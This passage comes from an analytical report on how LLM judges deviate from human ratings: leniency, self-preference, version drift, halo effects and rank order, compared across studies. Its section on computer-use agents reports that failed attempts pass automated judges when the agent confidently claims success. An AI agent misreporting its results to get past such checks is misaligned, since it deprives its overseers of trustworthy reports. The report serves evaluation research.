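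|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility and coherence | +0.77 | +0.69 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Usefulness and specificity | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.43 |
| Faithfulness, correctness and trustworthiness | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.64 | +0.55 |

GPT-5.1's scores fit the usual explanation that LLM judges favor fluent prose. Comprehensibility and coherence account for about nine-tenths of its total excess over human ratings, and its scores for faithfulness, correctness and trustworthiness were level with human ratings or slightly below them. Claude-Opus scored higher than people on every criterion, and by a little more on substance than on form. A bias toward fluent prose would not by itself produce that pattern.

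A halo effect from the writing could raise LLM judges' scores above human ratings, but so could a tendency to score everything generously, and these figures cannot separate the two. The same explanations produced two different patterns, so the properties of the text cannot be the whole cause.

Even GPT-5.1's higher clarity scores may not show a bias toward fluent text, since the rubric asks the judge to reward clear explanations. GPT-5.1 may overvalue fluency, or the explanations may have been harder for people to follow than for a language model, which would be no surprise for technical text about neural networks. Higher correctness scores would be more worrying, because they could mean that the judge accepts fluent nonsense. GPT-5.1 did not rate correctness higher than the full panel did, but its ratings were slightly higher than those of the experts alone.

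The pattern is not universal either. The two judges that Haldar and colleagues tested on news summaries agreed least with experts on fluency, which they must mostly have scored too low. On learners' essays, judges were harshest on grammar but most lenient on cohesion, although both concern how a text reads. "Form" may therefore be too broad a category, since judges can be generous about organisation and strict about errors in the same text.

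### Other possible causes

Judges seem to favour their own answers in some settings. Wataoka and colleagues compared how often a judge agreed with human voters when they preferred its answer and when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they did not. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested, three of which underrated their own answers.

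That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (88%), so it was usually the better one. A good share of the exceptions may be close calls or careless votes, and an impartial judge would often side with GPT-4 on those too.

Self-preference cannot explain optimism bias in general. A Qwen model wrote the explanations that Claude-Opus and GPT-5.1 overrated, GPT-2 wrote the answers that Tiwari's two judges overrated, and people wrote the conference papers that the models in the study by Liu and colleagues overrated. Self-preference could still raise scores further where a model grades its own work, as OpenAI's o1 did in the study by Chen and colleagues. If Wataoka and colleagues are right about perplexity, the two causes are also hard to separate. Chat models learn from similar data, so one model's prose may be predictable to another, and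 a judge could favour text from another company's model for the same reason that it favours its own.

A judge may avoid the bottom of the scale however the text is written. Yu and colleagues found that their judges rarely called an irrelevant passage perfectly relevant but often called it somewhat relevant, which they describe as a systematic reluctance to use the lowest label. GPT-5-mini almost never gave chief executives the lowest rating, and most judges of code feedback accepted most of the invalid items.

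A tendency to avoid low scores would also explain why Tiwari's judges overrated short, weak answers from GPT-2, which were hardly polished. But GPT-5.6 Luna gave most learners' essays the lowest level for grammar, so any such tendency depends on the model, the task or the rubric.

A judge that does not work out whether an answer is right may accept it by default. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to reason step by step, and to 3 when it first saw a reference solution. The wrong answers were the same in all three conditions, so their wording alone cannot have caused the errors. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the questions when asked directly, but followed the mistake in the answers when grading them.

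Fluency might still raise scores when a judge fails to check an answer. The judge then has little besides the writing to base its score on, so it may assume that a confident, orderly answer is correct. The code with the memory leak looks like such a case, but nobody has yet shown that the same error would lower the score more in clumsier prose.

Compressing scores toward the middle of the scale could account for much of the surplus on GPT-2's answers and the weaker conference papers, but not on the explanations of neural networks. People rated those explanations about 4 out of 5, so compression should have made the judges' scores lower than the human ratings, but both judges scored them higher.

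Studies in which the same judges and people score both human and machine texts should help separate these causes, but their results conflict. The o1 model overrated its own feedback and underrated that of teaching assistants. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Qwen-72B scored human debaters about as people did and scored GPT-2's speeches almost two points lower. Human and machine texts also differ in much more than fluency, so a simple comparison between them can't isolate its effect.

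### The test that would settle it

The question calls for an experiment in which only fluency changes and both people and judges score the results. Let J be the judge's average score and H the average human score, for a fluent and a plain version of the same texts. The amount that fluency adds to the bias is

(J_fluent − J_plain) − (H_fluent − H_plain)

Rearranged, this is the judge's offset on the fluent versions minus its offset on the plain ones:

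(J_fluent − H_fluent) − (J_plain − H_plain)

Suppose a judge gives the fluent versions 8.0 and the plain ones 7.4, while people give them 7.0 and 6.8. The judge's scores exceed people's by 1.0 point on the fluent versions and 0.6 on the plain ones, so fluency adds 0.4 points to the gap. The remaining 0.6 points would need another explanation. If fluency raised people's scores as much as the judge's, it would add nothing to the gap, even if it raised both by a lot.

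This design also reduces the effect of a panel's strictness, which distorts ordinary offsets. A strict panel lowers both human averages by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the strictness. To ensure this, every rater should score equal numbers of fluent and plain texts, but never both versions of the same text. The students in Xu and colleagues' study compared the two versions side by side, which may have led them to discount differences in wording that would have affected separate scores.

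The plain versions would need to vary more than those Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, from slightly awkward to very clumsy, while keeping the same facts and order of argument. People should check that the content is the same, because a language model might miss the same changes as the judge. The rewriting model should also come from a different developer than the judge, to limit self-preference.

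Half of the texts should contain planted errors. If fluency makes judges miss errors, fluent prose should raise the scores of faulty texts more than those of sound ones, especially on correctness. If judges simply reward good writing, it should raise both by about the same amount, mostly on coherence and comprehensibility. Giving the judge a reference solution in half of the trials would show how much of the increase disappears once it can check the content.

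Such a study would need only about 400 texts. If the measured effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of one point on a 1–10 scale, that sample would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 points, small enough to detect a bonus of 2% of the range. Human scoring would be the main expense, since three raters for each of the two versions of every text would mean 2,400 ratings.

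## How the bias differs between judge models

Claude-Opus and GPT-5.1 scored the same explanations in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, yet for one network Claude-Opus's offset was more than twice as large as GPT-5.1's. Some of the bias therefore comes from the judge. Models that are lenient on one task are often harsh on another, so developers can't measure a judge's leniency once and subtract it everywhere.

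### Five models that scored one another

In the merchant-risk study by Wang and colleagues at Visa Research, the same five models wrote the explanations and judged them. Perplexity Sonar, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each described five levels of merchant risk, from very low to very high, and chose three merchant categories to illustrate each level. They had a public list of category names but no transaction data. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations, including its own, once with the models' names shown and once with the names replaced by "Expert 1" to "Expert 5".

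Twenty-six experts from a large payment network scored the same five sets with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written which. On average they gave Claude's set 8.88 out of 10, GPT-5.1's 8.81, Gemini's 8.20, Grok's 8.05 and Perplexity's 7.73. The judges' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts' when the names of the models that wrote the sets were shown, and 0.43 points higher when they were hidden. With names shown, the judge's score was higher than the experts' in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author, and 0.01 points lower in the other two.

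Wang and colleagues emphasise how the models scored their own work. GPT-5.1 gave its own text almost the same score as the experts did, Claude scored its own 0.20 points higher than they did, and Grok and Gemini overrated theirs by more than a point. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1 and Claude judge most like human experts. However, a model's score for its own text reflects both general leniency and self-preference. Averaging each judge's offsets over the other four authors' texts excludes self-preference.

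| Judge | Own text, names showing | Others' texts, names showing | Own text, names hidden | Others' texts, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.01 | +0.34 | −0.09 | +0.43 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.79 | +0.38 | +0.67 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.14 | +0.56 | +0.96 | +0.25 |
| Grok 4 | +1.03 | +0.58 | +1.07 | +0.60 |
| Average | +0.63 | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.39 |

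All five judges were lenient towards other models' texts, and they differed from each other much less on those texts than on their own. With names showing, their offsets spanned about a third of a point for other models' texts and more than a point for their own.

The judges' order by leniency also changed when the names were hidden. Claude went from the least lenient of the five to the second most lenient, Gemini dropped from +0.56 to +0.25, and only Grok kept its place. The claim that GPT-5.1 and Claude are closest to human standards therefore depends heavily on how they scored their own texts. On other models' texts with the names hidden, Perplexity and Gemini were closer to the experts.

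Some of this reshuffling may be noise. The paper describes ten separate scoring runs per judge, but under the published prompt, the judge is supposed to do all ten runs itself and report their mean and spread. Ten runs within one conversation aren't independent samples, so the small reported spreads may understate how much the scores would change if someone asked again. Three of the 25 totals with names visible also differ from the average of their five criteria by 0.2 to 0.4 points, though correcting them would change the averages in the table by at most 0.1.

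The panel of experts is large for this field. Even if each expert were equally strict with all five sets, the 95% margin on the panel's average would be about ±0.3 points, so the overall offset of +0.46 is probably real. The study's main weakness is its small sample of five texts, all on one subject. The experts also commented on how impressive the models' scores were, so they must have seen those scores at some point. If they saw them before giving their own, the true gap could be larger.

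Wang and colleagues also compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data and found rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.77. These correlations are evidence of how well the models assessed merchant risk, but they don't show whether the models' explanations deserved the experts' average score of 8.3 or the judges' average of 8.8.

### Why judges can't reveal a bias they share

The paper's main measure compares each judge with the other judges. If S_ij is the score that judge i gives to text j, the deviation is

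D_ij = S_ij − average of S_kj over all other judges k

Leaving judge i out of the average keeps its score from pulling the reference towards it. With five judges, including judge i would shrink every deviation by a fifth.

But this measure cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose each score is

S_ij = H_j + c + b_i

where H_j is the experts' score, c is a surplus common to all judges, and b_i is judge i's own leniency. Subtracting the other judges' average removes both H_j and c, leaving

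D_ij = b_i − average of b_k over all other judges k

If every judge scored every text three points too high, all the deviations from the judges' mean would be zero. The deviations for each text add up to zero, so unless the judges agree exactly, some will always appear harsh.

GPT-5.1 scored its own text 0.33 points below the other judges' average, and Claude scored its own 0.31 points below. Compared with the experts, GPT-5.1 was accurate and Claude slightly generous, so the gaps came from the other judges' greater generosity rather than from self-criticism.

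In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which covers the psychological safety of chatbots, Gemini gave an average score of 4.56, GPT-5 4.05 and Claude 3.67. Gemini flagged 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%. This paper also lacks human ratings, so we can't tell whether Gemini missed failures or Claude flagged too many replies.

The same study shows how easily general leniency can pass for self-preference. Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points above the average of the other two judges, but it scored replies in general about 0.7 points above them, so most of that gap is ordinary leniency. Claude scored its own replies 0.12 points below the other two, but it scored replies in general about 0.6 points below them. By its own standards, Claude was therefore kind to its own work. (If all three judges scored Claude's replies near the top of the scale, they would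 also have had less room to disagree.)

Self-preference varies between models even in studies of similar design. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how even-handed models are on political topics, using three judges that had also written some of the answers. Compared with the other two judges, Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points too high. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were within half a point of zero, so strong self-preference, which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed for its own merchant-risk text, is not a fixed trait of Google's models.

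### New versions of the same judge

Developers often replace a judge model with the next version from the same maker, expecting similar scores. Sunkavalli's essay audit tested this expectation on five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows the average change in score as a share of the scoring range, and a positive number means the newer model scores higher. The English figures are averages over the four sets of essays.

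| Change of judge | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3% | +3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1% | −2.0% |

On the 1000-point Portuguese scale, Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its students' marks drop sharply even if they wrote as well as before. The two Sonnet versions' scores correlated almost equally with the human scores (0.51 and 0.53), so correlation would not have revealed the drop.

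To test how large a difference chance could produce, Sunkavalli repeatedly reversed the sign of the difference between versions for randomly chosen essays, each time recording the largest average difference across the pairs. All five Portuguese changes exceeded the 99th percentile of these chance results. Random variation in the judges' output doesn't explain the changes either. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of that variation, moved the average score of each of the eleven judges tested by at most 9 points.

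The English results show that a change between model versions on one task may not apply to another. Nova 2 Lite was more generous than Nova Lite in both languages, but Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than Sonnet 4.5 in Portuguese and slightly milder in English. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in the serving software may also have contributed to these differences.

### Accepting failed computer tasks

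The broadest comparison of judges concerns computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models to decide whether agents had completed their tasks, using 1,019 recorded attempts on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. Each judge saw the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

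Three people independently labelled every attempt, and all three agreed on 75%. Senior reviewers decided the rest and discarded about a tenth of the attempts for quality problems. The final set contained 440 successes and 579 failures. The researchers also selected 284 difficult attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and about 70% of these were failures.

The table shows nine of the judges. The last two columns give the percentage of attempts that the judge accepted minus the percentage that people accepted, calculated from the published acceptance and rejection rates.

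| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Offset, all attempts | Offset, difficult attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | −7.2 | −5.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | −1.0 | +8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | +1.2 | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | +2.5 | +12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | +3.4 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 86.2% | +3.6 | +15.1 |
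| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | +10.1 | +35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | +16.2 | +54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | +30.4 | +68.3 |

By this calculation, 24 of the 27 judges accepted more attempts than people did. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the last two were within about a point of the human rate. On the difficult attempts, only GPT-5.2 was still stricter than people. The researchers place Claude Haiku 4.5 among the strict judges because it rejects many real successes, but when most attempts are failures, the failures it wrongly accepts outnumber the successes it wrongly rejects.

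Across all the judges, about two-thirds of the errors were incomplete tasks marked as complete, probably because the judges rely too much on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%. This leniency has more to do with reliance on the agent's claims than with a preference for good prose, so a failed attempt can pass if it ends with a confident claim of success.

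The human standard was also deliberately strict. An agent failed if it gave a correct answer without checking it in the browser or app, and the judges' prompt included the same rule. Judges that applied this rule loosely would look lenient in this comparison, even if an ordinary user would have been happy with the answer.

### Is any family of models always lenient?

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) provides another comparison on the same kind of material. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 difficult questions about culture and language and graded 302 answers from three models. The rubric added points for required content and subtracted points for errors the grader had found. Five judge models then applied the same rubric, but none graded answers from its own company's models, which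 ruled out bias towards their own answers.

GPT-5.4 scored the answers 1.1 percentage points lower than the human graders did. The other four judges scored them higher than the human graders, by 2.0 points (Grok 4.3), 3.3 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 6.1 points (Claude Opus 4.7) and 6.6 points (Qwen Plus). Only one person graded each answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the Egyptian and Iraqi graders may have differed in strictness.

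The table below compares these results with those from the two-judge study, the merchant-risk study, the essay audit and *OSReward*. Offsets are percentages of the scoring range, except in the Arabic column, where they are percentage points of the rubric score. Ranges in the merchant column run between the results with names shown and with names hidden, and cover only other models' texts. In the English essay column, the GPT and Gemini figures come from Rao and Callison-Burch's study of learners' essays, and the rest come from the audit.

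| Family | Neural-network explanations | Merchant risk | Portuguese essays | English essays | Computer tasks | Arabic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus: +11.8 to +14.8 | Sonnet 4.5: +2.5 to +4.5 | six models: −18.9 to −5.6 | five models: −31.4 to −17.2 | four models: −1.0 to +10.1 | Opus 4.7: +6.1 |
| GPT | GPT-5.1: +5.5 to +6.0 | GPT-5.1: +3.4 to +4.3 | | GPT-5.6 Luna: −32.0 | eight models: −7.2 to +16.2 | GPT-5.4: −1.1 |
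| Gemini | | 2.5 Pro: +2.5 to +5.6 | | 3.8 Flash: −19.3 | four models: +3.6 to +12.8 | 3.1 Pro: +3.3 |
| Grok | | Grok 4: +5.8 to +6.0 | | | | Grok 4.3: +2.0 |
| Qwen | | | Qwen3-32B: −5.5 | Qwen3-32B: −16.0 | seven models: +10.1 to +30.4 | Plus: +6.6 |
| Llama | | | two models: −4.0 and +3.0 | two models: −21.1 and −19.1 | | |
| Nova | | | three models: −14.8 to −2.3 | three models: −21.9 to −11.6 | | |

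The direction of the bias depends more on the task than on the company that made the judge. Every judge in the table was lenient on the neural-network explanations and merchant risk, and every judge tested on the English essays was harsh. Grok is the only family with no negative offset, but it appears in just two columns.

The same model can also be lenient on one task and harsh on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly lenient on merchant risk but scored the English essays too low by 21.7% of the scoring range. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of the Portuguese essays, yet it accepted computer tasks at a rate 10.1 percentage points higher than people did. These studies also used different prompts and different human raters, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the reversals.

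The audit offers a cleaner comparison because one researcher gave both collections of essays to the same models. If severity were a stable trait, the judges would rank in roughly the same order in both languages. Across the eleven judges with complete results, the rank correlation between their Portuguese and English offsets is only about 0.32, too low to rule out chance with so few judges. Sunkavalli's own analysis found that five of the eleven changed severity substantially between the collections, although the collections also differed in language, rubric and type of essay.

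Gemini models also tend to be more generous than GPT models when both score the same material, though this tendency is weaker. It held for the Arabic answers, the learners' essays and the chatbot conversations in *aipsy-judge*. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 rated descriptions of neural-network components higher than GPT-5.4 did for three of the four models that had written them. But the tendency is too unreliable to use for choosing a judge, since GPT-5.1 was more generous than Gemini 2.5 Pro on merchant risk once the names were hidden, and two older Gemini models were harsher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on Estonian ninth-grade essays.

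### Larger and newer judges

Larger judges are less biased in some model families, but not all. In *OSReward*, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, accepted 15.1 percentage points more attempts than people did, compared with 8.6 for GPT-5 mini and 1.2 for the full GPT-5. Among the Qwen3-VL judges, the surplus was 22.7 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 30.4 for the one with 30 billion and 25.2 for the one with 235 billion. The 30-billion model may have done worst because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

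Training on the task reduced the bias more than size did. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100,000 verdicts that several strong judges had agreed on. Its surplus over human ratings fell from about 22 points to about 2. A 35-billion-parameter model with the same training had nearly the same surplus.

Results on student essays are evidence that leniency is not mainly a problem of small models, although the two judges that overrated GPT-2's answers were small. Of the five judges that Kucia and colleagues tested on essays, the largest, with 120 billion parameters, differed most from human graders, and it scored lower than they did. A larger model may reject more bad work without matching human standards more closely.

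Newer models were usually less lenient when judging computer tasks. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 16.2 percentage points above the human rate, while the rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were all within 4 points of it. The gap also fell from 12.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 10.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the trend because it rejected too many attempts.

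In the audit, only two of the five newer judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, were closer to the human scores on the Portuguese essays than the models they replaced. The other three were further away. Making judges stricter would reduce the error on computer tasks but increase it on essays that they already score too low.

Most of the offsets in the cross-study table are for models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 models that scored learners' essays are newer, and both gave lower scores than human raters did.

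*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent judge models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated how positive or how toxic sentences were on scales converted to 1–7, and 10 to 15 people rated each sentence. Across 240 combinations of model, prompt, scale and task, the average offset from the human ratings was 0.11 points in either direction, under 2% of the range. These ratings don't measure quality, though, and a higher toxicity rating than people gave is not a more generous one.

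In a second task, the same ten models were given the correct answers to very difficult questions and marked other answers as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, so even a judge that made only one kind of error would be only slightly too lenient or too harsh overall. But the share of errors that were wrong answers marked correct differed by as much as 56 percentage points between models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model affected the results more than the prompt or the scale did in both tasks.

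Judges from late 2026 are not clearly harder to influence than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for biases such as position and sentiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On average, the tests changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures measure how easily verdicts change, so they don't show whether the newer judges score text higher or lower than people do.

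## Whether inflated scores keep the right order

Many developers use an LLM judge only to learn which of two texts or systems is better, and inflated scores don't necessarily prevent that. Some people argue that although judges often score too high or too low, the error is about the same for every text, so the ranking doesn't change.

In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges scored English essays about 19% of the range too low on average, yet the best judges ranked them nearly as well as a trained person did. Across the four sets of essays, the best judge's scores correlated with one human rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the second human rater's correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. On one set the best judge did better than the second rater, at 0.69 against 0.62. The strong judges in *Debatable Intelligence* also ranked speeches much as people did, even though they scored GPT-2's speeches almost two points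 lower.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) provides similar evidence. Judges seemed to match human scores better when they compared research papers with one another than when they scored each paper alone. That advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the scores. The absolute scores had been in the wrong place on the scale, but they ordered the papers about as well as the comparisons did.

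### What has to be true

Let d and e be two texts, and suppose people score d higher. The judge's score for each is the human score plus an offset:

J_d = H_d + b_d and J_e = H_e + b_e

The judge keeps d above e only if

H_d − H_e > b_e − b_d

An LLM judge keeps the human order of two texts only if the gap between their human ratings is larger than the extra amount by which the judge inflates the weaker text's score. If it inflates both scores equally, the order never changes. The same condition applies to two quality dimensions, or to the average scores of two systems.

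The condition depends on the difference between the offsets, not their size. Suppose people give two answers 7.0 and 6.5. A judge with offsets of +2.0 and +2.3 gives 9.0 and 8.8, which is far too generous but in the right order. A judge with offsets of 0 and +0.6 gives 7.0 and 7.1, which is the wrong order, even though its average bias is only 0.3, compared with 2.15 for the first judge.

Sunkavalli's analysis of the Portuguese essays gives a rough idea of how equal real offsets are, because it splits the variation in scores into its sources. The judges' general severity varied with a standard deviation of about 64 points on the 1000-point scale. Each judge also scored particular essays higher or lower than its general severity would predict, with a standard deviation of about 59 points after removing random variation between runs. A judge's offset therefore varies from essay to essay nearly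 as much as general severity varies between judges. If the scores follow a bell curve, two judges would put about 22% of pairs of essays on the same topic in opposite orders, even with every score averaged over three runs.

When a developer compares two systems on hundreds of texts, many of the differences between the judge's scores and human ratings cancel out, but only if they are unrelated to which system wrote the text. If the judge overrates a style that one system always uses, the errors favour that system, and adding more texts makes the wrong result look more certain.

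### Seven dimensions and two judges

The averages reported in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* contradict its claim that judges and people put the seven quality dimensions in the same order.

The rank correlation for GPT-5.1 on the first network, the VAE, shows why. Rank 1 is the highest score, tied dimensions share the average of their ranks, and the average of all seven ranks is 4. The last column gives the product of the two ranks' distances from 4.

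| Dimension | People's score | People's rank | GPT-5.1's score | GPT-5.1's rank | Product of distances from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.16 | 1 | 4.94 | 1 | 9 |
| Specificity | 4.14 | 2 | 4.40 | 3 | 2 |
| Correctness | 4.05 | 3 | 3.86 | 7 | −3 |
| Faithfulness | 4.03 | 4 | 3.94 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.01 | 5 | 4.77 | 2 | −2 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.90 | 6 | 3.89 | 6 | 4 |
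| Usefulness | 3.82 | 7 | 3.94 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | | | 11.5 |

The squared distances from 4 add up to 28 for people and 27.5 for GPT-5.1, whose total is smaller because of the tie. Spearman's correlation is therefore

ρ = 11.5 / √(28 × 27.5) = 0.41

The table below shows the same calculation for the other three comparisons. Seven dimensions make 21 pairs, and the last column counts the pairs that the judge and people ranked in opposite orders, excluding ties.

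| Judge and network | Spread of human averages | Spread of judge's offsets | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus, VAE | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1, VAE | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 7 |
| Claude-Opus, CNN | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, CNN | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 5 |

With seven items, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. Seven items are also too few to rule out moderate agreement. Still, the order does not stay the same, contrary to the claim.

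The order changes mostly because GPT-5.1's offsets vary more between dimensions than people's average scores do. On the VAE, people's averages for the seven dimensions were within 0.34 points of one another, while GPT-5.1's offsets from those averages differed by up to 0.97. For example, people scored correctness 0.04 points higher than comprehensibility, but GPT-5.1's offset was −0.19 for correctness and +0.76 for comprehensibility, so it scored comprehensibility 0.91 points higher.

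Unequal offsets do not always cause reversals. On the CNN data, GPT-5.1's offsets were almost as uneven, but the largest went to coherence, which people already rated highest, so it only widened that lead. Claude-Opus had much more even offsets there but did worse, because people's averages were so close that small differences in offset reversed their order.

The researchers also misdescribe the human order. They say that people and judges both scored comprehensibility and coherence highest. On the VAE, people ranked comprehensibility fifth of seven and Claude-Opus ranked it sixth, so the description fits only GPT-5.1. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that all groups of human raters scored coherence and specificity highest. This is closer to the overall averages, but the beginners who rated the CNN explanations ranked comprehensibility first and coherence fifth.

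It is fair to ask whether there was a human order to preserve. Kendall's W measures how similarly a group of raters order a set of items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. It was 0.260 for the VAE and 0.083 for the CNN. Assuming these figures cover the nine raters of each network, the average rank correlation between two raters is roughly

(9W − 1) / 8

which gives 0.17 for the VAE and −0.03 for the CNN. A standard test finds slightly more agreement than chance would produce for the VAE (p ≈ 0.03) and no sign of any for the CNN (p ≈ 0.6). The researchers read both values as evidence that raters agreed on which dimensions were better, but for the CNN the raters' orders were about as similar as random ones.

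The judges' scores preserve some of the human order. Claude-Opus ranked usefulness last on both networks, as people did. GPT-5.1 ranked trustworthiness sixth on both, also as people did, and coherence first on both, where people ranked it first or tied for first. But it ranked correctness last on both, while people ranked it third and fifth. A developer who relied on GPT-5.1 would therefore try to improve the explanations' correctness rather than their usefulness, which people ranked last.

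Even the order of the two systems depends on the judge. People scored the CNN explanations 0.04 points higher than the VAE ones, GPT-5.1 scored them 0.02 higher, and Claude-Opus scored them 0.08 lower. A 0.04-point gap between two different human panels means very little, so neither judge is clearly wrong. A developer who saw only Claude-Opus's scores could not tell that the order was uncertain.

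### Halo blurs the profile of a text

Separate scores for coherence, correctness and so on are useful only if the judge really assesses them separately. A simple way to write a halo effect is

J_d = (1 − h) · H_d + h · M + b_d

where M is the judge's overall impression of the text and h, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the halo. The impression is the same for every dimension, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them, and the condition for keeping their order becomes

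(1 − h) · (H_d − H_e) > b_e − b_d

Halo shrinks the real gap between two dimensions. This never reverses their order by itself, but it means a smaller difference in offset can. With h at 0.5, the gap in human ratings has to be twice as large to keep the order under the same difference in offset.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found an early sign of halo in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers looked for a few hidden factors behind its scores for five dimensions. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would mean that the factor fully explains the score. A judge with a strong halo would produce this pattern, but so would a fair judge if the better models wrote answers that were more correct, more complete and better written.

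Sunkavalli tried to separate the two by fitting a model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, then measuring whether the leftover variation was still correlated across competencies. On the Portuguese essays, this residual correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was close to zero on one English set and 0.26 on the other. This seemed to show that judges were at least as prone to halo as people.

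But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different dimensions. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same traits of the same English essays as the human raters, the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set.

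Sunkavalli regards the question as open. He ordered the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first, and the measure is unstable. The human raters' values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed the same raters together with the judges. The audit gives no good reason to think that judges have more halo than trained people, though it doesn't firmly prove that they have less.

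Scoring each criterion in a separate request does seem to reduce halo. In a further test, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate request for each of the five competencies. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch judged one criterion at a time in their main runs, partly to reduce halo. Their judges still scored grammar far more harshly than cohesion, so separate requests don't make the offsets equal.

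A judge that distinguishes between criteria does not necessarily do so as people do. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score the SummEval news summaries on four criteria, using a separate prompt for each. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the scores for one criterion matched those for another. A higher value means the rater distinguished less between the criteria. The average was 0.45 for the crowdworkers, but 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5.

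On that measure, both judges resembled the experts. But the experts' coherence scores tended to match their relevance scores, and their fluency scores tended to match their consistency scores. Gemma 3's scores matched most closely for coherence and fluency (0.53), where the experts' diverged (−0.17). Its scores diverged most for fluency and consistency (−0.42), although the experts' matched fairly well (0.43). Gemma 3's four scores would give a reader a clear profile of each summary, but one that often differed from the experts'.

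### Misplaced scores in a reasonable order

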